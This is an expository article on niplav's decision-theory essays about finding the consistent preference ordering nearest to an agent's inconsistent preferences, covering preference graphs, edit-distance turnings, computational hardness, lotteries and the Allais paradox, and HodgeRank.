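# niplav's "Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones" and value learning

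## The essay's question and the theory it starts from

*Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* is an essay in decision theory that the pseudonymous writer niplav posted on 18 July 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Decision theorists usually model a rational agent as one whose preferences obey the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Experiments show that people break these axioms. niplav asks which preferences that obey the axioms are nearest to the ones such an agent already has. The�question matters to anyone who wants to trade with the agent, help it or predict it, and to an agent that wants to stop losing out because its own preferences break the axioms.

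There are three main texts. The first, the 2022 essay, is a LessWrong post from July 2022, copied from a page niplav had begun on his own website that March. He called it a draft, with working but very slow code for one special case, and hoped to expand it within about half a year. The second, niplav's 2023 revision, is the same website page as he last modified it on 25 July 2023, with a faster calculation, corrected figures and more on choices under uncertainty. The third, the successor essay, is niplav's *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, which is far longer and takes the form of an academic paper, with definitions, theorems and proofs. He had mostly finished it a year before he posted it, on 22 October 2024 according to LessWrong's *Utility Functions* index page. When a reader asked whether it was a paper, niplav answered that it had appeared only on LessWrong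 and his own site.

### The four axioms

The axioms concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over options. An example is a 30% chance of an apple, a 65% chance of a banana and a 5% chance of a clementine. Getting an apple for certain is also a lottery, in which the apple has probability 1.

Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes the first of three lotteries at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, it also likes the first at least as much as the third. Continuity requires that, for any three lotteries ranked from best to worst, the agent finds some mixture of the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one. The fourth axiom, independence, requires that an irrelevant addition not reverse a preference. In niplav's example, someone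 who likes apples more than bananas should also prefer an even chance of an apple or a clementine to an even chance of a banana or a clementine, since the clementine half is the same in both.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it had a utility function U, which assigns a number to each option, and ranked lotteries by their average utility: U(lottery) = Σ p(option) · U(option). Continuity and independence apply only to lotteries, so when every option is certain, only completeness and transitivity can fail. Most of niplav's results concern this simpler setting.

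Completeness fails in ordinary ways. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) describes Mira, who loves both marbles and matchsticks, but for different reasons. Offered a bag of marbles or a box of matchsticks, she may be unable to say that either is at least as good as the other. This is easy to confuse with indifference. If Mira were indifferent, she would like each at least as much as the other, so adding one marble to the bag should make her prefer it. If the two are incomparable for her, she likes neither at least as much as the other, and the extra marble may still leave her unable to compare them.

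niplav uses his own taste in cake as an example of preferences that violate transitivity. Given a cake with fruit in it, he always prefers less fruit and more cake, yet he usually prefers pure fruit to pure cake. If he started with a bowl of fruit and replaced a little of it with cake at each step, he would prefer each mixture to the one before, but at the end he would rather have the fruit back.

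Someone whose preferences run in a circle can lose money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic with three job contracts on offer who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She holds contract A. The dean offers to swap it for C for 20 dollars, and she pays because she prefers C. She then pays another 20 to swap C for B, and a third 20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can offer her C again. Because her preferences are strict, at every step there is some price small enough that she would still rather pay it and swap.

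Eliezer Yudkowsky tells the same story with pizza toppings and a loss of one cent in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). He adds that he has not said how the victim ought to resolve the inconsistent preferences, only that some better alternative must exist. niplav's essay starts from the question of how to resolve them. The academic could escape the dean by giving up any one of her three preferences, and the argument that shows they are circular doesn't determine which one she should give up.

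### Preference graphs and the nearest consistent preference

To compare possible repairs, niplav draws the preferences as a directed graph, called a preference graph. Each option is a point, and an arrow from one option to another means the agent prefers the first. Incomparable options have no arrow between them, and options the agent is indifferent between have an arrow in each direction. The preferences of Gustafsson's academic form a triangle, with arrows from A to B, B to C and C to A.

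The main example in the 2022 essay has seven options and seven arrows: a to b, b to c, c to d, c to e, e to f, f to g, and g back to b. Transitivity fails because of the loop through b, c, e, f and g. Completeness also fails, because 14 of the 21 pairs of options have no arrow. Transitivity can fail even without a loop. If there are arrows from a to b and from b to c but none from a to c, the axiom already fails, so a gap in the preferences can break both axioms at once.

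A consistent ordering is a strict ranking of all the options, without ties or cycles, drawn with an arrow from each option to every option below it. With n options, there are n! consistent orderings among the 2^(n²) possible preference graphs, which include graphs with arrows from an option to itself. Three options give 6 consistent orderings among 512 graphs, and four give 24 among 65,536, so nearly all possible preference graphs are inconsistent in this sense.

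The general scheme does not depend on graphs. niplav asks for a set P of possible preferences, a set C of consistent ones, and a distance d that gives a number for how far any member of P lies from any member of C. The last ingredient is a function t that takes a preference p and returns the member of C nearest to it:

t(p) = the c in C for which d(p, c) is smallest.

niplav calls the function a turner and its results turnings, partly "because I want to be a little extra" and partly because mathematicians were not yet using the words.

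niplav wants to keep as much of the original structure as possible, and the distance defines what "as much as possible" means. Consistency alone is not enough, because an agent that is indifferent between everything satisfies all four axioms, a result he says would make little sense. For graphs he uses the edit distance, which is the number of arrows that one must add or remove, and he grants that whether a given repair is the right one depends on this choice. For lotteries the 2022 essay has candidate structures for P and C but no definite proposal for d or t.

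The 2023 revision also says that a good representation should be able to express violations of every combination of the axioms, ideally with exactly one object for each inconsistent preference, and that some part of it should contain only consistent preferences. Graphs meet this standard for completeness and transitivity, but niplav suspects that they miss another kind of inconsistency. Suppose someone offered tea or coffee takes tea, but offered tea, coffee or cocoa takes coffee. A graph records how tea compares with coffee only once, but here the comparison depends on whether cocoa is offered. One option, which niplav raises without settling, is to draw arrows in both directions. This would record the conflict but not when each preference applies.

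### What the scheme takes for granted

The strict ranking niplav requires rules out ties. He excludes them "mainly for the purposes of simplicity" and doubts that this changes much. However, the scheme then treats indifference between two identical coins as a defect, even though it violates none of the four axioms. It also erases the graph's distinction between indifference, shown by two arrows between a pair of options, and incomparability, shown by none. Removing one of the two arrows, or adding one where there are none, produces a strict ranking. In both cases, either ranking of the pair is one edit away, and the method gives no reason to favour one of them.

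A larger assumption is that the axioms are the right target. The 2022 essay says that agents with inconsistent preferences are reliably exploitable and fare worse. The dean example supports this well enough for circles, but the case is weaker for gaps. An agent that keeps what it holds whenever the alternative is incomparable never completes the dean's circle, provided its other preferences do not form one. The successor essay acknowledges that incomplete preferences are hard to translate into behaviour. Gustafsson treats incomparable options as interchangeable, but an agent might instead fall back on a default or choose at random, and random choice again leaves it exploitable on average. *There are no coherence theorems* argues more generally that none of the theorems people usually cite state that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to choose strategies that are worse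 for it than some available alternative. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows only that the axioms hold exactly when a utility function can represent the preferences, not that an agent ought to satisfy them.

niplav does not really contest this. In a short summary of the project, niplav (2023) wrote that he had selected the axioms "purely out of convenience", because they are the standard model in economics, and that his choice was no endorsement of them as an ideal. The successor essay is a little warmer, tentatively concluding that they are worth taking as a standard, but it also puts a 57% probability on some better theory replacing them. On posting it niplav listed things he now wanted to change, and the first was to soften the confidence in the axioms, since there had been "some good criticisms". His hope is that the lessons would carry over to whatever theory comes next. For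 the general scheme that seems fair, as one can put a different set in the place of C. The results about particular graphs would carry over only if the new theory still asked for a complete ranking.

The scheme also assumes that somebody has already told real inconsistencies apart from unusual but coherent tastes. niplav sets this aside in a parenthesis as a separate problem, but it is a substantial one. *Consistencies as meta-preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. This person repeatedly pays to travel round the same three cities, which looks just like the academic paying the dean, but the traveller's preferences are coherent. They look inconsistent only because the options are described too coarsely, as "San Francisco" rather than "San Francisco on a working day".

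Options can also be described too finely. As niplav notes in the summary, if each option is a complete history of the universe, one can interpret any behaviour as maximising expected utility. No inconsistency is then left to repair. So the method needs a list of options at a sensible level of detail before it can start, and its result depends on that list.

### Precursors and the claim to novelty

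niplav places the 2022 essay closest to a post by Aird and Shovelain (2020), so close that although he believes he reinvented the approach, he may have read their work and forgotten it. They imagine a space of states, for example with more or less wealth and more or less security, and attach to every point an arrow for the direction in which the agent would like to move. Where the arrows swirl, the preferences are circular, and Aird and Shovelain outline a way of separating out the swirl. This resembles what the successor essay later does with preferences of different strengths more than it resembles counting arrows.

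The successor essay surveys the field more widely. Economists had studied in detail how people choose a small reward now over a larger one later, yet plan to do the opposite when both are far off. niplav found that they modelled this inconsistency without trying to resolve it. Sun and colleagues (2017) approached the problem through data cleaning, recovering hierarchies from noisy classifications by removing as few arrows as they could. Kirchner (2022) trained a neural network to infer a utility function from preferences that contained cycles, and could reconstruct the ordering even when 10% of the comparisons were noise. niplav found no academic work that investigated his specific question.

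His own proofs count against a broad reading of that statement. To show that his method is computationally hard, he uses Slater's problem, the established mathematical problem of finding the ranking that reverses the fewest arrows in a graph with exactly one arrow between every two options. This is the same as niplav's question for an agent with complete preferences and no ties.

Philosophers and computer scientists had also studied a related question. In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2021) study an agent with a consistent ranking who must accept new information that conflicts with it. The agent should give up no more of the old ranking than necessary. Their model is the 1985 theory of belief revision by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose initials give AGM its name. They cite earlier work by Hansson and by Grüne-Yanoff that connected changes of preference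 to changes of belief.

Haret and Wallner's first example is small enough to run through niplav's method too. An agent ranks 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, then learns that 3 is better than 1, which makes the comparisons circular. Haret and Wallner keep the new comparison and choose between the old ones by how much each matters to the agent. If "1 over 2" matters more, the resulting order is 3, 1, 2. If "2 over 3" matters more, it is 2, 3, 1. If both matter equally, the agent drops both and keeps only "3 over 1".

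niplav's method gives no arrow priority, so three rankings tie as nearest: those two and the original 1, 2, 3, which discards the new information. The tie also depends on drawing only the comparisons the agent states. Adding the arrow from 1 to 3, which follows from the old ranking by transitivity, makes the original ranking the single nearest one, at one edit against three for each of the others. Under niplav's method, an agent that reports its inferences along with its judgements would therefore give its old views extra weight. Haret and Wallner avoid this by treating only neighbouring comparisons in the old ranking as basic.

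Given these differences, niplav's claim to novelty holds in a narrow form. Haret and Wallner start from a ranking that was consistent until something external disrupted it, and Slater's problem allows neither missing comparisons nor ties, whereas niplav accepts any graph. The claim is strongest for his aim of covering violations of all four axioms. But two of these, continuity and independence, apply only to lotteries, and the successor essay reports no satisfactory method for lotteries in general.

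## Finding the consistent ordering closest to a set of preferences

When every option is certain, niplav has a complete method. It lists every possible ranking of the options, counts the arrows on which each ranking differs from the preference graph, and keeps the rankings with the lowest count. In the successor essay, niplav names this method EGEDmin, after the edge-graph-edit distance it minimises.

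Suppose an agent has three options, a, b and c, and its only preference is for a over b. The ranking a, b, c contains three arrows. The agent already has one of them and needs to add the other two, so the distance is 2. The rankings a, c, b and c, a, b are just as close. The other three rankings put b above a, so reaching any of them requires deleting the agent's only arrow and adding three new ones, a distance of 4. The agent therefore has three turnings, all of which put a above b, with c at the top, in the middle or at the bottom.

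In the seven-option example from the 2022 essay, five of the seven arrows form a loop from b through c, e, f and g back to b. The other two run from a to b and from c to d. A ranking cannot contain a loop, so at least one of the five arrows must be removed, and removing one is enough. That leaves six arrows. A ranking of seven options has 21, so 15 must be added, and the distance is one removal plus 15 additions, or 16.

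How many rankings lie at that distance depends on which arrow goes:

| Arrow dropped | What remains fixed | Turnings |
|---|---|---|
| g to b | a, b, c, then e, f, g in order, with d anywhere after c | 4 |
| b to c | c, e, f, g, b in order, with a anywhere before b and d anywhere after c | 29 |
| c to e | e, f, g, b, c, d in order, with a anywhere before b | 4 |
| e to f | f, g, b, c in order, with a before b, and d and e after c | 6 |
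| f to g | g, b, c in order, with a before b, and d, e and f after c, e before f | 6 |

Of the 5,040 possible rankings, 49 are turnings. The first version of the code returned only one of them, the alphabetical order from a to g, and niplav noted that it matched the solution he had proposed beforehand. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the code tried rankings in alphabetical order and replaced its current answer only when it found a strictly closer one, so it returned the first ranking it tried.

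### Why only deletions matter

Every ranking of n options has the same number of arrows, one for each pair, which makes N = n(n − 1)/2. Suppose the preference graph has m arrows and a certain ranking requires deleting D of them. The remaining m − D arrows already belong to the ranking, so the repair has to add N − (m − D) more. The distance is therefore

D + N − (m − D) = N − m + 2D.

In the seven-option example this gives 21 − 7 + 2 = 16. Since N and m are the same for every ranking, the rankings that need the fewest edits are those that need the fewest deletions. The arrows deleted to reach such a ranking form a minimum feedback arc set, a smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. niplav proves this in the successor essay and uses it to build a second algorithm, which always returns the same turnings as EGEDmin. This algorithm finds every minimum feedback arc set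 and, for each one, removes its arrows from the original graph and lists all the rankings that fit the remaining arrows. The table above follows this procedure.

The 2022 essay left open whether adding information to someone's preferences is a larger change than removing it. A short calculation shows that, for this method, the answer makes no difference. Let each deletion cost r and each addition cost s, both positive. The total cost of reaching a ranking is

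rD + s(N − m + D) = s(N − m) + (r + s)D.

This distance is smallest where D is smallest, whatever the two weights are, so the turnings stay the same. A reader of the 2022 essay suggested counting removals as 1.5 times worse than additions. That would have raised some of the distances without moving any ranking ahead of another.

Weighting some arrows more heavily than others can change which consistent orderings are nearest. If deleting the arrow from b to c counted twice as much as deleting any other, the 29 orderings that drop it would no longer be among the nearest, leaving 20.

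Allowing ties would matter too, because a consistent result could then have more than N arrows, and the number of deletions would no longer determine the number of additions. In the earlier example, the academic prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Turning her preferences into a strict ranking takes one deletion and one addition, while making her indifferent between all three contracts takes three additions and no deletions. If deletions and additions count equally, the strict rankings are closer, by 2 edits to 3, but if a deletion counts more than twice as much as an addition, complete indifference is closer. niplav had said that replacing an agent's preferences with indifference between everything would make little sense, so someone who allowed ties would have to choose these weights carefully.

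### How long the search takes

Seven options can be ranked in 5,040 ways, ten in about 3.6 million, and twenty in about 2.4 quintillion. The 2022 algorithm, which niplav called "absolutely infeasible", ran a general routine for the edit distance between two graphs on every ranking. Computing that distance is hard when one must first work out which point in one graph corresponds to which point in the other. Here the options have names, so the correspondence is already known, and the distance is just the number of arrows that appear in one graph but not the other. The website version (niplav, 2022), revised in July 2023, counts these arrows directly. This makes each ranking quick to check but doesn't reduce the number of rankings.

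Another question in the 2022 essay is whether the search can at least be made exponential instead of factorial. A standard technique called dynamic programming achieves this. The algorithm builds the ranking from the top down. Placing an option next requires deleting any arrows from it to options already placed, and the number of deletions depends only on which options are above it, not on their order. The algorithm therefore only has to store the best result for each set of options, and n options have 2^n sets. For twenty options, that is about a million sets instead of 2.4 quintillion rankings.

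A method that avoids exponential growth altogether is unlikely to exist. niplav shows this by proving that finding turnings is at least as hard as Slater's problem, the search for the ranking that reverses the fewest arrows. Reversing an arrow takes one deletion and one addition, so a ranking that reverses k arrows lies at distance 2k, and the nearest rankings are exactly the solutions to Slater's problem. niplav cites Hudry's *On the complexity of Slater's problems* (2010) for the result that this problem is NP-hard. A method for finding turnings whose running time grew only as a power of the number of options would therefore yield such methods for many other problems that computer scientists believe have none. Finding just one turning is also NP-hard.

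Finding the closest consistent ordering is hard even when the agent has compared every pair of options, as in Slater's problem. *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem is NP-hard for Tournaments* proves that the corresponding graph problem, finding the smallest set of arrows whose deletion removes every cycle, is NP-hard when every pair of options is joined by an arrow.

These results concern the worst case, however. An arrow that lies on no loop never needs deleting, and one can repair separate groups of loops independently. In the seven-option example, a and d are on no loop, so they don't affect which arrow to drop. An agent with hundreds of options and a few small loops might need very little computation to find one turning. The hard cases are those in which an agent's preferences loop through most of its options.

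### Ties between the nearest rankings

niplav calls the number of turnings a graph's confusion. It is 1 when the preferences are already consistent, and it reaches its maximum of n! when the graph has no arrows at all. An agent that is indifferent between all its options, with arrows in both directions between every pair, also has confusion n!, because every ranking then deletes one arrow from each pair. In both cases the method returns every possible ranking.

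Inconsistent preferences can still have a single closest consistent ordering. niplav gives an example in which the agent ranks a, b, c and d in that order, except that it prefers d to a. Every loop in the preference graph includes the arrow from d to a, so deleting that arrow removes them all. Deleting any other single arrow leaves at least one loop, so the closest consistent ordering is unique.

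Such cases become rarer as the number of options grows. In the 2022 essay niplav gave a 20% probability to the average confusion rising steadily with the number of options, 50% to its falling steadily and 30% to no clear pattern. It rose. niplav reports these figures in the successor essay, covering every possible graph for up to five options and random samples for six and seven:

| Options | Graphs | Mean confusion | Mean as a share of all rankings | Graphs with a single turning |
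|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 1.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 512 | 2.625 | 44% | 28.1% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 4.91 | 20% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 33,554,432 | 9.43 | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 90,927 (sample) | 18.1 | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| 7 | 1,580 (sample) | 36.4 | 0.7% | 3.6% |

The mean roughly doubles with each extra option. niplav conjectures that it grows without limit but could not prove it. For one to five options, the numbers of graphs with a single turning are 2, 8, 144, 10,752 and 3,306,240. He was surprised that this sequence was not in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Dividing each count by n!, so that graphs differing only in the names of their options count once, gives 2, 4, 24, 448 and 27,552. That sequence was not in the encyclopedia either, and he named it the niplav numbers.

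The column of shares, which follows from niplav's means, is less discouraging. The number of turnings grows, but they make up a rapidly shrinking fraction of all rankings, so the preferences rule out a growing share of them. It is also unclear how much of this applies to people. In a graph drawn at random from all possible graphs, a quarter of the pairs have no arrow and another quarter have arrows both ways, and few people are likely to be undecided about so many pairs.

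Undecided pairs can cause ties. If two options are adjacent in a turning and the agent has no strict preference between them, swapping them produces another turning, because the order of every other pair stays the same. A turning can therefore be unique only if the agent strictly prefers each option to the one directly below it.

But complete preferences without any indifference can have many turnings too. *Slater orders and Hamiltonian paths of tournaments* bounds their number by the largest possible number of Hamiltonian paths, which are routes that follow the arrows and visit every option once. For example, an agent could have ten copies of the academic's three-way loop, stacked so that it prefers every option in a higher loop to every option in a lower one. Each loop has three equally good repairs, and the choice in one loop does not affect the others, so this agent has 3^10 = 59,049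 turnings even though it has compared every pair among its 30 options.

Adding every preference that the existing ones imply, before looking for the closest orderings, can create more ties. niplav asked in 2022 whether this step would matter, and in the seven-option example it raises the number of turnings from 49 to 120. The loop leads from any of its five options to any other, so each pair in it receives arrows in both directions. Option a then stands above everything and d below everything, but the five options between them can come in any order.

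An agent that wants to act on its repaired preferences has to deal with the ties. The successor essay suggests treating the turnings as voters and applying methods from social choice theory, or borrowing the Borda count from work on moral uncertainty, where it helps people choose between options that ethical theories rank differently. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option below it in each ranking.

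These suggestions give different best options when applied to the 49 turnings. Under the Borda count, c comes first with 219 points and a second with 209. In a head-to-head vote, a beats c by 25 turnings to 24. The Borda result looks odd because the original agent preferred a to b and b to c, and preferred no option to a. It occurs because dropping the arrow from b to c leaves a and d free to move, which produces 29 of the 49 turnings. All five repairs delete a single arrow, but counting each turning as one vote gives extra weight to the repair that leaves the most undecided. Giving each repair one vote instead would avoid this, but the edit distance does not determine which way to count.

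### What a turning preserves

niplav proves that if the agent strictly prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, every turning ranks the whole group on top. If a ranking places some outsider above a member of the group, then somewhere in that ranking an outsider is directly above a member. Swapping these two restores one of the agent's arrows and changes no others, so the new ranking is two edits closer to the agent's preferences, and the old one was not a turning. So if an agent strictly prefers every good option to every bad one, no turning ranks a bad option above a good one, even if the agent's preferences among the good options and among the bad ones are muddled.

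niplav also considers a more local kind of order. An agent may have inconsistent preferences over food in general but perfectly consistent ones over fruit, and it would be natural to want these to survive. He defines a consistent part as a subset of options that the original preferences already rank consistently and to which one cannot add another option without losing that consistency. A method preserves consistent parts if each of them appears, in its original order, in at least one of the rankings the method returns.

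EGEDmin fails this test with only four options. Suppose the agent prefers d to c, c to both a and b, and both a and b to d. This creates two loops, one through a and one through b, which share the arrow from d to c. Deleting that arrow breaks both loops, while any other repair takes at least two deletions. The two turnings are therefore c, a, b, d and c, b, a, d. Options c and d formed a consistent part, since adding either a or b would complete a loop, but both turnings rank c above d. niplav extends the construction to consistent parts of any size.

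Because the method counts arrows, it gives up the preference that causes the most conflict. Here that is the preference for d over c, which conflicts with more of the agent's other preferences than any of those does. Whether giving it up is right depends on how much the agent cares about d and c, which the graph does not record.

Failures of this kind are uncommon in small graphs. For an average consistent part, niplav finds that 98.4% of the turnings preserve it when there are four options, and 96.9% when there are five. In samples of graphs with six and seven options, the figures are 95% and 93.2%. He conjectures that the average falls to zero as the number of options grows. The percentages are slightly inflated because they include graphs in which some options have arrows to themselves. Such options cannot belong to any consistent part, so there are fewer and smaller parts to preserve.

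### Why no short list can keep every consistent part

A different method could preserve every consistent part, but it would have to return a very long list of rankings. niplav proves this with the stacked loops described above, using k loops of three options each, where every option in a higher loop is preferred to every option in a lower one.

A consistent part can't contain all three options from any loop, because they form a cycle. It must contain two from each loop, because if it had fewer, we could add another option without creating a cycle. There are three ways to choose two options from a loop, and the choice in each loop is independent of the others, so a graph with k loops has 3^k consistent parts.

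A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three arrows in each loop, so it can contain at most 2^k of the 3^k consistent parts. Covering them all therefore takes at least 3^k / 2^k = (3/2)^k rankings.

For the academic's single loop, this means at least two rankings, so any method that returns one strict ranking must reverse one of her three preferences. The minimum is 58 rankings for 30 options in ten loops, and 3,326 for 60 options. Because this minimum grows exponentially, no method can preserve every consistent part of every graph with a list whose length is polynomial in the number of options.

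The same argument limits speed, since writing out an exponentially long list takes exponentially long. The successor essay's theorems establish that preserving consistent parts conflicts with short lists and, separately, with short running times. Its conclusion instead states that short lists conflict with short running times, but a useless method that always returned the options in alphabetical order would have both.

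niplav notes one possible way round the limit on speed. In the stacked graph, one can describe all the consistent parts compactly by listing the three choices for each loop and saying that every combination is allowed. A method might describe its rankings in the same way without writing each one out. He suspects that other graphs would not permit such a compact description, but he did not find one.

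## Strength of preference and choices between lotteries

So far, every option has been a certain outcome. Once an agent chooses between lotteries, it is impossible to search through every ranking, because even two options give infinitely many lotteries, one for each probability between 0 and 1. The agent's preferences can also violate continuity and independence.

### How choices between lotteries go wrong

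Continuity fails when the presence of a risk matters but its size does not. Suppose someone prefers a holiday to a weekend at home, and a weekend at home to a broken leg. They would take a safe holiday, but would stay at home if the holiday carried any chance of a broken leg, however small. Then no mixture of holiday and broken leg is exactly as good as staying at home. niplav notes that this pattern makes sense for an agent that dislikes gambling itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern meant the axiom to exclude this attitude.

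The best-known failure of independence is the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. It involves two choices, one between A1 and B1 and one between A2 and B2:

| Lottery | Nothing | 1 million dollars | 5 million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B1 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| A2 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| B2 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

In experiments, people tend to prefer A1 to B1 but B2 to A2. Write U(0), U(1) and U(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring A1 to B1 means that

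U(1) > 0.01·U(0) + 0.89·U(1) + 0.10·U(5), so 0.11·U(1) > 0.01·U(0) + 0.10·U(5).

Preferring B2 to A2 means that

0.90·U(0) + 0.10·U(5) > 0.89·U(0) + 0.11·U(1), so 0.01·U(0) + 0.10·U(5) > 0.11·U(1).

The two results contradict each other, so no utility function fits both choices. niplav derives the same contradiction from independence. In both pairs, the lotteries differ only in an 11% portion of the probability, where one gives 1 million for certain and the other gives a 10 in 11 chance of 5 million. The remaining 89% gives the person 1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second, whichever lottery they pick, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

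At least one of the two preferences must be given up, and the axioms do not determine which. The alternative is to describe the prizes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than getting nothing from a long shot, and if these count as different outcomes, the contradiction disappears.

EGEDmin, niplav's method for options that don't involve chance, can't detect the problem because an ordinary preference graph leaves out how the lotteries are related through their probabilities. If we treat the four lotteries as separate options, the graph has only two arrows, from A1 to B1 and from B2 to A2, and no loop. The method returns six turnings, all of which keep both arrows. Each is a complete and transitive ranking, but none of them fits the expected values of any utility function.

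### What each representation can hold

In his notes on lotteries in the 2022 essay, niplav wrote "Curl in the vector field?" under intransitivity and nothing under failures of independence.

The most direct approach uses a graph in which every lottery is a point. This is equivalent to an arbitrary relation over lotteries, and it can represent any violation of the axioms. In the 2023 revision, niplav gives an example with two options, a and b, in which the agent always prefers a higher chance of b, except that it prefers a for certain to b for certain. In another example, the agent also prefers a higher chance of b, but can't compare lotteries in which the probability of a is above 55% with those in which it is lower.

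Counting edits works for the first example, where reversing a single arrow makes the preferences consistent, but it fails for the second. The natural repair there is to make the agent prefer more b everywhere, which adds infinitely many arrows. Making it prefer more a everywhere would overturn most of its preferences, but this also takes infinitely many edits, so we can't distinguish the two repairs by counting edits.

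Arbitrary relations can also be too complicated to store. In an extreme example from the successor essay, an agent prefers every lottery in which some program can compute the probability of outcome a to every lottery in which no program can. niplav found no method for repairing relations of this kind.

A field of arrows is easier to work with. With three options, every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the certain options. The arrow at each point shows how the agent would most like to shift the probabilities from there, like the arrows Aird and Shovelain drew over levels of wealth and security. Circular preferences make the arrows circulate, and curl measures this circulation. If a field on a space without holes has no curl, its arrows all point uphill on some landscape, whose height can serve as utility. Aird and Shovelain proposed keeping this uphill part of the field.

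On the triangle of lotteries, removing the circulation isn't enough to make preferences fit expected utility. The landscape must also be a flat slope, with all its arrows parallel, because expected utility changes by the same amount whenever a percentage point of probability moves from one given option to another, wherever the agent starts. Allais's choices violate this condition. Going from A1 to B1 takes 11 percentage points of probability from 1 million and gives 10 to 5 million and 1 to nothing. Going from A2 to B2 makes the same shift. On a flat slope, this step leads uphill from both starting points or from neither, but on a curved landscape without any circulation, it can lead downhill from A1 and uphill from A2, which is the Allais pattern.

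niplav wanted to find the consistent field that required the least turning and shrinking of the arrows, but gave no formula. If we measure the change by the squared difference between old and new arrows, and require the same arrow everywhere, the solution is simply the average of all the old arrows. However, this requires knowing the agent's preferences at every point of the triangle, and it gives lotteries that the agent will never face as much weight as common ones. A smooth field also has no way to record the sudden jump in the holiday example.

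The remaining structure is a graph of certain outcomes rather than lotteries, in which each arrow has a weight for the strength of the preference. The weights are consistent if they add up. For example, if a beats b by 2 and b beats c by 2, then a must beat c by 4. Consistent weights amount to a utility function. A graph with inconsistent weights can contain loops, missing comparisons, and strengths that don't add up even without a loop.

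However, weighted arrows can't represent the Allais pattern. Preferring A1 to B1 requires the preference for 1 million over nothing to be more than ten times as strong as the preference for 5 million over 1 million, while preferring B2 to A2 requires it to be less than ten times as strong. niplav gives a simpler example with lotteries that yield either a or b. The agent prefers a 75% chance of a to a 25% chance, but prefers a 30% chance of a to a 70% chance. The first preference requires an arrow from a to b, and the second requires one from b to a. Drawing both arrows would show that the preferences conflict, but not which lotteries are involved.

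The successor essay ends without a satisfactory structure for preferences over lotteries. Arbitrary relations can represent any such preferences, but there is no known method for making them consistent. A good method exists for weighted arrows, but they cannot represent the most famous violation of independence.

### Turning strengths into scores

niplav uses HodgeRank to repair inconsistent preferences with weighted arrows. Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed it in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) to rank things like films from large and very incomplete sets of ratings. Before choosing HodgeRank, niplav rejected PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, because it doesn't always put the best option first, even when the preferences contain no loop.

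HodgeRank gives every option a score s, so that the differences between scores match the strengths of the preferences as closely as possible. It minimises the sum, over all arrows, of

(s(preferred option) − s(other option) − strength)².

If there is one arrow between every two options, we can calculate the solution for each option by adding the strengths of the preferences for it, subtracting the strengths of those against it, and dividing the result by the number of options.

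Suppose a beats b by 2, b beats c by 2, and c beats a by 1. Option a scores (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3, b scores (2 − 2)/3 = 0, and c scores (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. Comparing these scores with the original strengths gives:

| Preference | Strength | Difference in score | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| b over c | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| c over a | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

The leftover is the same on every arrow and runs round the loop, so it favours no option over another. HodgeRank has split the preferences into this circular part and a consistent part, which ranks a above b above c. Without the strengths, the loop would be the same as the one in the academic's job contracts, with three equally close repairs. With the strengths, HodgeRank selects one repair, which here drops the weakest preference.

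Jiang and colleagues use the size of the leftover as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. In this example the squared strengths add up to 9, and the circulation accounts for 25/3 of that, or 93%. So the ranking a, b, c explains very little of the agent's preferences, even though it is the best available fit.

The leftover can also show where the inconsistency lies. Jiang and colleagues split it into circulation around loops of three and circulation that appears only around longer loops. If most of it is around loops of three, the ranking is unreliable for options ranked close together but reliable for those ranked far apart. They imagine a group of gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first.

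The scores can serve as a utility function for lotteries. With the scores above, an even chance of a or c is as good as b, and the resulting preferences satisfy all four axioms. But this assumes that the strengths are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which reflect how an agent trades off risks. If they come from a rating scale instead, the agent's choices between lotteries may be quite different from those the scores imply.

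HodgeRank's scores are fast to compute, taking on the order of n³ steps for n options, but splitting the leftover into its two kinds can take up to n⁹. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) reports using a variant of the method to rank 17,770 films from about 100 million ratings by 480,189 Netflix viewers.

One weakness is that a voter can gain by exaggerating when the strengths come from several voters. In niplav's example, one voter rates a at 4 and b at 3, a second rates b at 4 and c at 3, and a third rates c at 4 and a at 3. All three options score 0. If the first voter instead reports 5 for a, 3 for b and 1 for c, the scores become 1, 0 and −1, which is the order that voter wanted. This matters less for a single agent, unless its preferences come from competing parts of its mind, a possibility niplav mentions but doesn't pursue.

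### Ranking without strengths

HodgeRank can also repair an ordinary preference graph. niplav's HodgeResolve gives every arrow a strength of 1, calculates the scores and ranks the options by them, leaving options with equal scores tied. Leaving ties in place keeps the method fast and gives a single result, whereas listing every way to break them could take factorial time.

HodgeResolve is faster than EGEDmin because it only has to fit real-valued scores, which is a standard calculation. EGEDmin looks for the strict ranking that contradicts the fewest arrows, and that problem is NP-hard.

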